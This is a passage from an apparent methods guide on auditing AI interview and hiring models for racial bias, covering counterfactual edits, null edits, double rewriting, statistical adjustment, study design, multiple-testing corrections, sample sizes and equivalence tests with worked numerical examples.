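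The auditor can ask the model to identify the attribute in both the original and the edited material. Suppose it identifies race correctly in 95 percent of unedited clips but gives the intended answer for only 60 percent of edited ones. The model can recognize race, so the editing is probably at fault. If the figure is 60 percent for both, the model either has trouble recognizing race in these recordings or is reluctant to state it, and a better edit may not help.

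### Uptake by group and direction

An overall uptake figure can hide large differences between applicants. In the invented figures below, the auditor edits White applicants to look Black and wants to know whether the model penalizes women or men more.

| Case | Applicants | Uptake | Effect among moved clips | Average effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 90% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| A | Men | 45% | −2.0 | −0.9 |
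| B | Women | 90% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| B | Men | 45% | −4.0 | −1.8 |

In case A, the model penalizes women and men equally, but the average effect is twice as large for women because the edit works twice as often on them. In case B, the penalty is twice as large for men, but their lower uptake makes the average effects equal. If the other assumptions hold, dividing each group's average effect by that group's own uptake gives the correct penalty. Dividing by overall uptake, which is 67.5 percent with equal numbers of women and men, would make case A appear to show penalties of 2.7 points for women and 1.3 for men.

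Uptake can also depend on the direction of the edit. If a model assumes that applicants are White unless the evidence is strong, a modest edit may make it perceive a Black applicant as White but not a White applicant as Black. The auditor should edit clips in both directions and report uptake separately for each, with the number of clips and a margin of error. An uptake of 80 percent measured on 100 clips has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

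### When to discard items

The auditor should discard a pair of clips if people cannot see the intended change, or if the edit breaks a rule the auditor wrote down in advance. If people can see the change but the model does not register it, the auditor should keep the pair. Such a pair shows how the model perceives applicants, and any change in the model's score may reveal another effect of the editing tool.

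Setting a minimum share of valid edits for the whole collection is also sensible. Khanbayov and Kurban required 95 percent. One collection of photographs with recoloured objects reached only 70 percent after seven rounds of improvements, so they excluded it. In 16 of the 30 failures they examined, the new colour was not noticeable. An auditor who finds low uptake can also improve the edit over several rounds, using pilot clips that are kept out of the audit.

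All of this has to happen before the auditor sees any scores. Suppose perceived race has no effect, but random variation lowers the score by 2 points on 50 clips and raises it by 2 points on another 50. The average change is zero. An auditor who expects a penalty looks more closely at the clips whose scores rose, finds small faults in 20 of them and removes those. The other 50 clips have just as many faults, but nobody checks. The average change is now

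(50 × −2 + 30 × 2) / 80 = −0.5 points,

and the audit reports a penalty that does not exist. An auditor who hoped to clear the model could produce the opposite error by inspecting only the clips whose scores fell. If a fault comes to light after scoring, someone who has not seen the scores should check every clip for it, and the auditor should report the result both with and without the affected pairs.

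## Detecting and correcting unintended changes

An edit that changes the race a model perceives may also change other things that affect the score. Some of these are off-target changes, which come from the editing tool. If voice-conversion software makes an applicant sound muffled, for example, a better program could produce the same accent without the muffling. Other changes come from the cue itself, which is called co-movement. If the new accent suggests that the applicant grew up poor, a cleaner recording won't remove that impression, because a real person with that accent would make it too.

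An auditor can look for unintended changes by comparing the two files, then either repair them or introduce the same flaw into both versions. Changing the cue for one attribute may also change what the model infers about other traits, even if nothing else in the file differs, so the auditor has to measure those inferences too. Whether to remove these shifts depends on which effect the audit is meant to measure.

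Editing software can also introduce its own associations. For example, software meant to change only the face might also give the Black version cheaper-looking clothes. This is still an off-target change, because the auditor can restore the original clothes and keep the new face.

### Null edits

An auditor can measure an editing tool's influence most directly with a null edit, which passes the input through the tool without changing the attribute. For example, the auditor can use the software to replace a White applicant's face with another White face. The invented scores below continue the earlier example in which editing blurred the picture.

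| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original clip of a White applicant | 62.0 |
| Null edit, with another White face | 61.5 |
| Edit, with a Black face | 60.4 |

The tool alone changes the score by 61.5 − 62.0 = −0.5 points. Comparing the edited clip with the original would include this loss and give 60.4 − 62.0 = −1.6. Comparing it with the null edit excludes the loss, because both versions have the same blur, and gives 60.4 − 61.5 = −1.1. Both versions should therefore pass through the same tool, even when one of them needs no change.

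A null edit has to make the tool do the same kind of work as the real edit. Imai and Nakamura found that language models told to repeat a text usually reproduced it word for word. Repetition would be a poor null edit for a tool that rewrites letters, because it keeps the typos that rewriting would correct. It would be better to ask for a reworded letter from another applicant of the same race. Similarly, re-saving a video measures the effect of compression but not of redrawing a face.

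Sound needs its own null edit. In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026) passed campaign advertisements through an open video model whose output frames looked much like the originals, but they note that open models cannot yet reproduce sound faithfully. An auditor who edits only the face should therefore copy the original soundtrack into every version. If the auditor edits the voice, the null edit should convert the original voice to another of the same perceived race.

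A null edit can raise some scores and lower others yet have an average effect of zero, so the auditor should also check how much it changes individual scores.

The auditor should make null edits for both groups, because a tool that has no effect on White applicants' scores may still affect Black applicants' scores. For example, image editors can lighten dark skin more often than light skin.

### Rewriting twice

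If the cue is a name, a program can replace it without changing anything else, so there are no unintended changes to correct. Dialect and tone run through the whole text, so the auditor may need a language model to rewrite it, and the model may also tidy the text.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a correction for this problem in *RATE*. They were studying reward models, which score language models' answers and often guide their training, to learn how much the scores depend on attributes such as length or sentiment. When they asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a film review, it usually corrected the spelling too.

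Their solution is to rewrite each text twice:

1. Take a text and note whether it has the attribute (W = 1) or not (W = 0).
2. Ask the language model to rewrite it with the opposite value.
3. Ask for another rewrite that restores the original value.
4. Score the two rewrites and compare them with each other, leaving out the original.

Let R be the score and Re(y, w) the result of rewriting text y to have value w. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

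R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text that starts without it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging the first kind of difference gives the effect among texts that had the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that did not. The overall effect is the average of these two, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

Suppose a model perceives a letter as coming from a Black applicant and gives it 70 points. The letter has typos that lower its score by 3 points, and the true advantage of being perceived as White is 1 point.

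| Version | Typos | Perceived race | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Black | 70 |
| Rewritten | No | White | 74 |
| Rewritten back | No | Black | 73 |

The first rewrite differs from the original by 74 − 70 = 4 points, mostly because of the spelling, but from the second rewrite by 74 − 73 = 1 point, which is the correct difference.

The original is still useful as a check. If rewriting had changed only the attribute, the letter's score would have returned to 70, so the final score of 73 shows that something else changed too. Reber and colleagues found a shift of this kind when they changed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then changed it back. A return to the starting score is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, since two unintended changes may have cancelled out.

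### What double rewriting assumes

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the attribute W, other features Z that rewriting never changes, and features ξ that it might change, such as spelling. Their first assumption is that the direction of the rewrite does not affect the distribution of ξ afterwards. Their second is that the score is a sum,

R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ),

so that spelling, for example, has the same effect on the score whatever the value of the attribute. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

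[A(1, Z) + E B(ξ)] − [A(0, Z) + E B(ξ)] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z).

The language model's mistakes can vary, as long as their average effect is equal in both directions. The proof shows that the method works under these assumptions, but not that a particular tool satisfies them.

The first assumption fails if the tool writes better prose for White applicants. Suppose it adds polish worth 2 points when writing the White version and removes it when writing the Black one. The letter then scores 76 after the first rewrite and 73 after the second, so the method returns 3 points instead of the correct 1. If the polish remained after the second rewrite, the final score would be 75 and the method would correctly return 1 point.

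Null edits, in which the tool rewords a letter without changing the perceived race, can expose this problem. The auditor first uses a simple program to put a Black name and a White name into the same letter, keeping its typos. In the example, the Black version scores 70 and the White version scores 71. The auditor then has the tool make a null edit to each version. The Black version's score rises by 3 points to 73, and the White version's rises by 5 points to 76. The 2-point difference comes from polish that the tool adds only for White applicants.

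The second assumption fails if the model penalizes the same flaw more heavily in one group. Suppose typos cost 3 points when the model perceives a Black applicant but only 1 point when it perceives a White one:

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Read as White | 73 | 74 |
| Read as Black | 70 | 73 |
| Advantage of being read as White | 3 | 1 |

Double rewriting removes the typos from both versions of the letter and puts the effect of perceived race at 1 point. That is correct for clean letters, but the applicant's letter had typos and lost 3 points because of perceived race. The rewriting corrected the mistakes that the model judged differently depending on perceived race. An auditor who suspects such a pattern should use an edit that leaves the mistakes in place.

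The proof also assumes that the unintended changes after one rewrite have the same distribution as those after two. This is reasonable for spelling, because few typos remain after the first rewrite. It is less reasonable for video, where each pass through the software may add more blur.

Suppose being perceived as Black lowers an applicant's score by 2 points and each pass through the editing software lowers it by 0.5. A White applicant's clip that starts at 62 scores 59.5 after an edit to look Black and 61 after an edit back, so the estimated effect is 59.5 − 61 = −1.5. A Black applicant's clip that starts at 60 scores 61.5 after an edit to look White and 59 after an edit back, so the estimate is 59 − 61.5 = −2.5. Averaging equal numbers of clips from each group gives the correct −2. A null edit avoids the problem more simply, because both versions then go through the software once.

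### How well double rewriting worked

Reber and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they roughly knew. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much starting with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The effect should have been close to zero.

One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to restore the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite method compares the original with the first rewrite, so it would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of zero. Across the collection, adding more typos increased the error of the single-rewrite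 method and of a simple comparison of averages, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The advantage was smaller in a test of whether a review's length affected a program that classifies its sentiment. The researchers changed the mix of reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one was short. This strongly affected the simple comparison of averages. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted slightly downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

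They also applied the method to leading reward models, where nobody knew the true effects. In simple comparisons, longer answers received much higher scores, but the effect of length was considerably smaller when measured with double rewriting. Reber and colleagues conclude that the models' reputation for favouring long answers may come mainly from poor measurement.

None of these tests involved race or sex, and some of the rewriting went wrong in ways that matter for an audit. A neutral question about folding clothes had no clear sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it had become a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A letter that gives no hint of the applicant's race poses the same problem, because the language model has to invent a cue and may produce a caricature. The auditor should therefore read a sample of both rewrites. Rewriting is inexpensive,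 at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Adjusting for the other features

Imai and Nakamura offer a statistical method that does not require edited pairs. It compares texts that have the attribute with texts that don't, and adjusts for the other features that affect the outcome. A neural network learns those features, so the researcher doesn't have to list them in advance.

The researcher first has an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word. The model must be open because the method uses its internal representation, the numbers from which it produces the text. For Llama 3, Imai and Nakamura used the 4,096 numbers attached to the last token (a word or part of a word).

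A neural network condenses this representation, H, into a summary f. It then uses f to predict the outcome, as μ₁(f) for texts that have the attribute and μ₀(f) for texts that do not. Another model then estimates π(f), the probability that a text with that summary has the attribute.

Let T be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and let Y be its outcome. The estimated effect is the average over all texts of

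μ₁(f) − μ₀(f) + T(Y − μ₁(f)) / π(f) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(f)) / (1 − π(f)).

The first two terms give the predicted effect. The other two correct it for errors in the predictions, with more weight on texts whose attribute is unusual given their other features. The researcher trains the networks on one part of the data and calculates the effect on another, then swaps the parts, so that the networks cannot rely on memorized outcomes.

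Adjusting for the whole representation, H, would fail because H determines the text, and the text determines whether the attribute is present. The probability of having the attribute given H is therefore always 0 or 1. If a text mentions military service, every text with the same H also mentions it, so there is no text without it to use as a comparison. The summary avoids this problem by keeping only the information that helps to predict the outcome. Some earlier methods also trained their summary to predict the attribute, which reintroduces the problem.

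Imai and Nakamura demonstrated this in a simulation with 5,000 observations, each with 4,096 numbers. Sixteen of the numbers determined the attribute, and the rest determined the other features that affected the outcome. They repeated the simulation 200 times with a true effect of 1.

| What the method adjusted for | Typical error (root mean square) | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
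|---|---|---|
| A summary of suitable size | 2.1 | 96.5% |
| A summary from an oversized network | 4.2 | 76% |
| A summary also trained to predict the attribute | 4.3 | 85% |
| The whole representation | 6.2 | 56% |

The suitable summary produced reliable intervals, but its typical error was twice the true effect, so it would rarely have detected that effect in a single study. The researchers could also choose the right network size because they had created the data.

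### A video test with a known answer

Nakamura and colleagues extended the method to video and tested it on 10,000 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, played by a program. Princess Peach sometimes floated at the top of the screen. The program ignored her, so her true effect on the number of times Mario jumped was zero. However, the researchers made her appear more often when there were pipes, which Mario has to jump over. She appeared 21 percent of the time when there were no pipes and 79 percent when there were three.

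Without adjustment, Peach seemed to make Mario jump more in every part of the video. Most of this error disappeared when the estimates were adjusted for the average number of pipes, but the 95 percent intervals still excluded zero throughout. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the average doesn't capture where the pipes were or when they appeared. Adjusting for the learned summary gave the estimates closest to zero, and their intervals generally included zero.

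An auditor who adjusts interviews for a short list of measurements, such as average brightness and number of smiles, could make a similar mistake. For example, the model may respond to a smile at the start of an answer but not to one at the end. The learned summary could capture that difference, but it currently covers only the picture and a transcript, so it would miss tone of voice.

Adjustment can't correct a fault that occurs in every edited clip and in no others. If software blurs all the Black versions and none of the White ones, the auditor cannot separate the effect of blur from the effect of perceived race. The estimated probabilities π(f) will be close to 0 or 1, a sign that the groups are not comparable. But if the software blurs 80 percent of the Black versions and 40 percent of the White ones, both groups contain blurred and sharp clips, and adjustment may work.

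Imai and Nakamura also suggest using edits to check the method. The researcher changes only the attribute in each text, collects new outcomes and estimates the effect again. If the edits worked, the new estimate should be close to the one from the original texts. With human readers this requires another survey, but an auditor only has to run the interview model again. Agreement between the two estimates would be reassuring, because a faulty editing tool would not distort the estimate from the unedited clips.

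### Edited pairs for decisions that cannot be rerun

Edited images can also help when the decisions have already been made. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, studied 232,089 Instagram posts by beauty influencers. The three had also run the pain experiment, but here they could not show people a second version of each picture and count the likes again, so they had to adjust for lighting, styling and everything else that might differ between posts showing lighter and darker skin.

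A standard image network describes each picture with 2,048 numbers. These include information about skin tone, so adjusting for all of them causes much the same problem as adjusting for a language model's whole representation. Liu and colleagues therefore copied every picture, changed the skin tone in the copy, and used the pairs to train an encoder, a network that produces a new description of each picture.

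Let Z be the description of the original and Z′ the description of the copy. The clothes and background are the same in both, so they largely cancel out in Z − Z′, which leaves mostly information about skin tone. The researchers trained one network to identify the darker picture from this difference, while they trained the encoder to make that impossible. They then removed most of the remaining information with

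Z_clean = Z − 0.95 (Z·d) d,

where d is the difference Z − Z′ scaled to length 1. This works like the subtraction that stops an ageing edit from also adding a smile. Finally, they predicted both likes and skin tone from Z_clean, and tested whether the part of skin tone that they could not predict was related to the part of likes that they could not predict.

The researchers call the copies deepfakes, but they made them by adjusting skin colour. Rough copies are acceptable because they are used only to train the encoder, and the likes all come from real posts.

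In simulations with known effects, the average error was 0.317 standardized units when the researchers adjusted for the standard description and 0.168 when they made no adjustment. Controlling for a description that contains the attribute can therefore be worse than not controlling for anything. With the new description, the error was 0.052. Nearly all of this error was systematic, so a larger sample would not remove it. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.043 for the full method and 0.050 for a version of the encoder without the competing network or the subtraction, so those two steps seem to account for little of the improvement.

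On the real posts, the estimated effect of darker skin was a loss of 1,455 likes with the standard description and 522 with the new one. The 95 percent interval for the new estimate ran from a loss of 1,070 to a gain of 26. The average post had 6,192 likes. Other prediction models, tried on 50,000 posts, gave estimated losses between 348 and 391 likes, none clearly different from zero. The pictures also don't show everything that affects likes, such as who follows the influencer and how Instagram promotes the post.

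An auditor who can run the interview model should score edited pairs directly. This method is more useful if the employer hands over old recordings and scores but the vendor refuses access to the model.

### Stating the other trait

None of these corrections removes co-movement. A null edit doesn't introduce the new cue, so it can't show what else the cue suggests. In double rewriting, every version that contains the name also carries its association with class. Statistical adjustment can account for signs of class elsewhere in a letter, but it can't separate a name from an association that always accompanies it.

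An auditor can test for co-movement by stating the suspected trait in both versions, as Butler and Broockman did with political party. For example, the auditor might find that a Black name lowers a letter's score by 3 points and also lowers the applicant's perceived class. The auditor then adds the same sentence about the applicant's class to both letters and repeats the test. The figures are invented, and the last column shows how much lower the model rates the applicant's social class in the Black version, on a ten-point scale.

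| Sentence added to both letters | Effect of the Black name | Difference in perceived class |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| "I am available from Monday." | −2.9 | 1.5 |
| "Both my parents are doctors." | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| "Both my parents are cleaners." | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Merely lengthening the letter, by adding the sentence about availability, makes little difference. Stating the parents' occupation reduces the penalty by a little over 1 point, so roughly that much of it depended on perceived class. If the auditor had mentioned only doctors instead of testing both occupations, the gap might have narrowed simply because both letters were already close to the maximum score.

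The difference in perceived class must also shrink. If it stays at 1.5, the model has not used the information, and an unchanged penalty does not show that class is irrelevant. The sentence may also mean something different in each letter. If the model assigns a lower probability to being a doctor's child under one name than the other, stating the occupation creates a new difference while removing the old one.

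A statement should be one that would normally appear in the material. Few applicants mention their parents' jobs, but many name a school or describe where they have lived. For a recorded interview, an actor can say the statement in the original recording, before the auditor edits the face or voice, so that both versions contain the same words and lip movements.

### Using cues with different associations

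Another test uses several cues that signal the same race but suggest different social classes. Suppose one Black name lowers perceived class by 2 points compared with the White name, while another raises it by 1. After we divide each name's effect on the score by uptake, the first name lowers the score by 3 points and the second by 1.5.

If perceived class has a constant effect on the score, and the names differ in nothing else that matters, then

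effect of the name = a + b × change in perceived class,

where a is the effect of perceived race with class unchanged, and b is the effect of one point of perceived class. The two names give

−3 = a − 2b and −1.5 = a + b.

Solving these gives b = 0.5 and a = −2, so perceived race lowers the score by 2 points. The first name lowers the score by another point because it also lowers perceived class. The second raises perceived class, which offsets half a point of the drop.

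The auditor should measure these changes by asking the audited model, and each name needs its own uptake figure.

An auditor can't test the formula with only two names, because a straight line always fits two points. A third name that lowers perceived class by 1 point should lower the score by 2.5. If it lowers the score by 4, the auditor should look for another difference between the names, such as how rare they are or whether they suggest that the applicant needs a visa.

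## Running the comparison and analysing it

Once the clips are edited and checked, the auditor must decide how to send them to the model, how many to send, and how to tell an effect from chance. Mistakes at this stage can hide discrimination or create the appearance of it, even if every edit is perfect.

### Pairs or random assignment

In a paired design, the model scores both versions of every clip, and the auditor analyses the difference between the two scores. A strong applicant tends to score well in both versions and a weak one badly in both, so most of the variation between applicants cancels out. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two language models in the same way, using the difference between their scores on each question.

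Some systems will not accept both versions. For example, a recruitment platform may reject a second application that contains the same answers. The auditor can then submit only one version of each clip, chosen by a coin toss. This also gives an unbiased comparison, but it needs far more clips because the variation between applicants no longer cancels out.

### Fresh sessions and repeated scores

Each request should start a new session, so that the model cannot use one version when it scores the other. The order of the requests matters too, because a vendor-hosted model can change during the audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a startup, and varied the founder's name and university. One model favoured founders from elite universities by 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of a run and 0.42 in the second, though the increase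 could be due to chance. If a model's average score drifted similarly, an auditor who ran all the White versions on Monday and all the Black versions on Tuesday would mistake the drift for an effect of race. It is safer to send the two versions of a clip close together, in random order.

Many models also give different answers to the same input. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven models to choose among five invented doctors and repeated 108 of the choices five times. On average, one model gave its most common answer 99 percent of the time, and another only 73 percent. The auditor can reduce this noise by averaging several scores for each version. Lowering the model's randomness setting would also reduce it, but the audit would then test a different set-up from the one the employer uses.

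Scoring one clip ten times is not equivalent to scoring ten clips. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for testing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes results look too precise. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

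The auditor also needs a rule for unusable answers. In Facchini's study, 251 of 248,400 answers did not follow the required format. In one model's run, these were concentrated in certain groups of founders and certain hours, so dropping them would have biased the comparison. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover a decision from each one.

### Ratings, rankings and list position

The interview model rates one applicant at a time, but other systems rank several side by side, and the two formats can give different results. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that signalled race and sex. When the models rated single requests from 1 to 5, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants, and Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower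 than White applicants, and Black applicants ranked about the same as White applicants.

An auditor should use the format the employer uses. If the employer uses both, the auditor should test both, since a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

In a ranking, the order of the list can also affect the outcome. The models in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had an extreme preference for the first name in a pair. In Gillani and Baig's audit, the model was 6.2 percentage points less likely to choose a doctor in fifth place on the list than one in first place. A woman's name raised the chance of being chosen by only 2.5 points. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, an effect of position would look like an effect of race. Each group should therefore appear equally often in every position. With two applicants, this means running both orders.

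### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting any scores, the auditor should write down the main outcome, the effect to estimate, the groups to compare and the rules for excluding clips. Gillani and Baig fixed their design and computed a hash of the design file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a related audit, did the same to prove that the design came before the results. A hash proves this only if someone else can confirm when the auditor recorded it, so the auditor should deposit it with a third party.

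If a plan has to change, disclosing the changes lets readers treat the altered analyses with more caution. Facchini froze a plan for the last of three studies, later departed from it on the outcome, the unit of analysis and the set of tests, and disclosed all three changes.

The plan should also list every test. An auditor who runs 36 independent tests at the 5 percent level has an 84 percent chance of at least one significant result even if the model treats everyone equally, because

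1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84.

Holm's correction deals with this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With 36 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Either correction has to cover all the tests the auditor ran, including those left out of the final report.

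### Systems that keep a memory

An auditor cannot test a social media feed twice under the same conditions, because the feed depends on everything the account has already seen and clicked. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem on X by comparing many matched accounts.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with a demographic profile and a political outlook. For every post, GPT-4o used the account's persona to decide whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions. For some accounts, they then randomly changed what X could observe: the location of the internet connection, the date of birth or the gender suggested by the display name.

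The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed verification and only 826 ran. These ran in November 2024 and produced 9,733 days of data. Days from the same account are related, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by account. They also checked that accounts did not drop out sooner in one condition than in another.

Morosini and colleagues measured how much more often six kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts, appeared in X's recommended feed than in its chronological feed. Averaged over all personas, 2 of the 18 effects of location, age and gender were significant, but neither was after correction. Among the 252 effects for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The same change seemed to increase a kind of content for some personas and reduce it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The researchers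 call this part of the analysis exploratory because each combination of persona and condition had only about 15 accounts.

This design keeps an account's instructions fixed, but not its history. If X shows an account different posts because the account appears older, its reactions to those posts shape the next day's feed. The estimated effect of age therefore includes this feedback as well as the direct effect. An auditor could get closer to the direct effect by comparing only the first posts each account receives.

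The same approach would suit a hiring platform that remembers applicants. The auditor would create accounts with identical histories, randomly assign each one a version of the interview to submit, and use the number of accounts, rather than the number of scores, as the sample size.

### How many clips

The number of clips in a paired audit depends on how much the differences vary and how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the effect, the auditor needs about

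n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ]² clips.

The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 from requiring 80 percent power, which means that an effect of size δ would produce a significant result 80 percent of the time. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points and the auditor wants to detect an effect of 1 point,

n = (2.80 × 8 / 1)² ≈ 502.

Detecting half a point would take four times as many clips. The auditor can estimate s from a small pilot, using clips left out of the audit.

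Without pairing, the calculation uses the variation between applicants. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each group needs

2 × (2.80 × 15 / 1)² ≈ 3,500 clips,

or about 7,000 in total.

Low uptake also raises the number of clips needed. If perceived race makes a 1-point difference but the edit changes the perceived race on only 80 percent of clips, the average difference is 0.8 points. The paired audit then needs 784 clips instead of 502.

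Repeating each score can reduce the number of clips the auditor needs, but it usually increases the total number of scores. Suppose half the variance of the paired differences, 32 out of 64, comes from the model's randomness. Scoring each version four times reduces that 32 to 8, so the total variance falls to 40 and the auditor needs only 314 clips. This takes 2,512 scores, compared with 1,004 for 502 pairs scored once. Repeats make sense when editing a clip takes much more time or money than scoring it.

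### Why more clips cannot replace more names

The calculation so far covers only the variation between clips. Suppose the auditor signals race with 10 Black names and 10 White names, and the effects of individual names vary within each group with a standard deviation of 2 points. Another 10 Black names would have given a somewhat different result. If the 8-point standard deviation covers only the remaining variation, the standard error for names in general is

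√(8² / n + 2² / 10 + 2² / 10).

More clips shrink the first term but leave the other two unchanged.

| Clips | Names per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 502 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 84 | 0.36 |

With a standard error of 0.89, the audit would detect a true effect of 1 point only about 20 percent of the time. The auditor could restore 80 percent power by using 2,000 clips and 84 names per group. The same problem arises with donor faces and voices, which are harder to collect than names.

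Facchini's study shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in those with White American names. A year later the advantage had disappeared. The change was statistically significant (p < 0.001) when Facchini treated each of the 5,400 answers per year as a separate observation. But those answers covered only six French names and six White American ones. With names as the unit, the corrected p-value was 0.13.

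In a planned check, Gillani and Baig found that names within the same group did not all have the same effect. Their margins of error for the effects of sex and ethnicity do not account for this variation, so the margins are probably too narrow for conclusions about names in general.

One simple solution is to average the results for each name, then compare the averages for the Black names with those for the White names. The auditor can also repeat the analysis with each name left out in turn, as *AgentFairBench* did, to see whether the result depends on any one name. This check can reveal a name with unusual results, but it does not make a short list of names more representative.

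### Forty thousand requests and no clear effect

Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* combines most of these choices. They tested whether the reversal Lukk found between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5.

They paired each of 12 applications or patient files per field with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists of four, with ties allowed.

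In the most important rankings, the four files differed in quality as well as name, to disguise the test. The table shows the principle with four lists.

| List | Strongest file | Second | Third | Weakest file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

Within any one list, the effects of race and quality can't be separated. Across all four lists, each race appears once at every level of quality, so the average ranks are comparable. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the order of the candidates in the same way.

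They planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three formats and three fields. None was significant after correction. These are the results for Black applicants compared with White ones in hiring, where a positive number favours Black applicants:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
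| Ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

The models may have slightly favoured Black applicants in the ratings. The interval for hiring just excludes zero before correction, and the advantage in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points. Both advantages are about half the size of the one Lukk reported.

The main planned test was whether the hiring gap between Black and White applicants changed between ratings and rankings. The estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, which Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence on its own that the reversal did not occur.

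### Equivalence tests and planted disparities

An auditor can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The auditor first chooses a margin, such as 1 point. If the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the effect lies between −1 and 1, the auditor can conclude at the 5 percent level that the effect is smaller than 1 point in either direction.

Suppose the estimated effect in the interview audit is −0.2 points. With a standard error of 0.36, the interval runs from −0.79 to 0.39, so the audit rules out an effect of 1 point. With a standard error of 0.89, the interval runs from −1.67 to 1.27, so the audit cannot rule out an effect of that size. Neither result is significantly different from zero, but only the more precise one is good evidence that any effect is small.

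Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings from Lukk's results. The hiring ratings passed. The first set of hiring rankings was too imprecise, so they collected 12,000 more ranked places and reported that they made this decision after seeing the first result. The combined data ruled out an effect larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a reversal of the published size remains possible there.

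Researchers can also test an audit by planting a disparity of known size and checking whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the triage rankings.

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates were close to the planted values, but only the two larger gaps were distinguishable from zero. The disputed effects are smaller than those gaps, so the equivalence tests are the better evidence.

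An auditor can test the statistical analysis by planting gaps in the rankings, but this does not show whether the models detected the names. To test the whole process, the auditor could instruct a copy of the interview model to deduct 2 points from every applicant it perceives as Black. If the audit of that copy finds no penalty, either the edit or the analysis has failed.

### Effects of the audit itself

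A candidate's position on the list had a larger estimated effect on the rankings than any demographic difference Vohra and Ravikiran measured. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data were not enough to establish which of the two effects was really larger.

The wording of the instructions also seemed to matter for a while. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated some of the hiring ratings with two reworded prompts, the small advantage for Black applicants became a large disadvantage.

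| Instructions | Average rating, Black names | Average rating, White names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 |
| First rewording, names dealt again | 3.23 | 3.17 |
| Second rewording, names dealt again | 3.27 | 3.24 |

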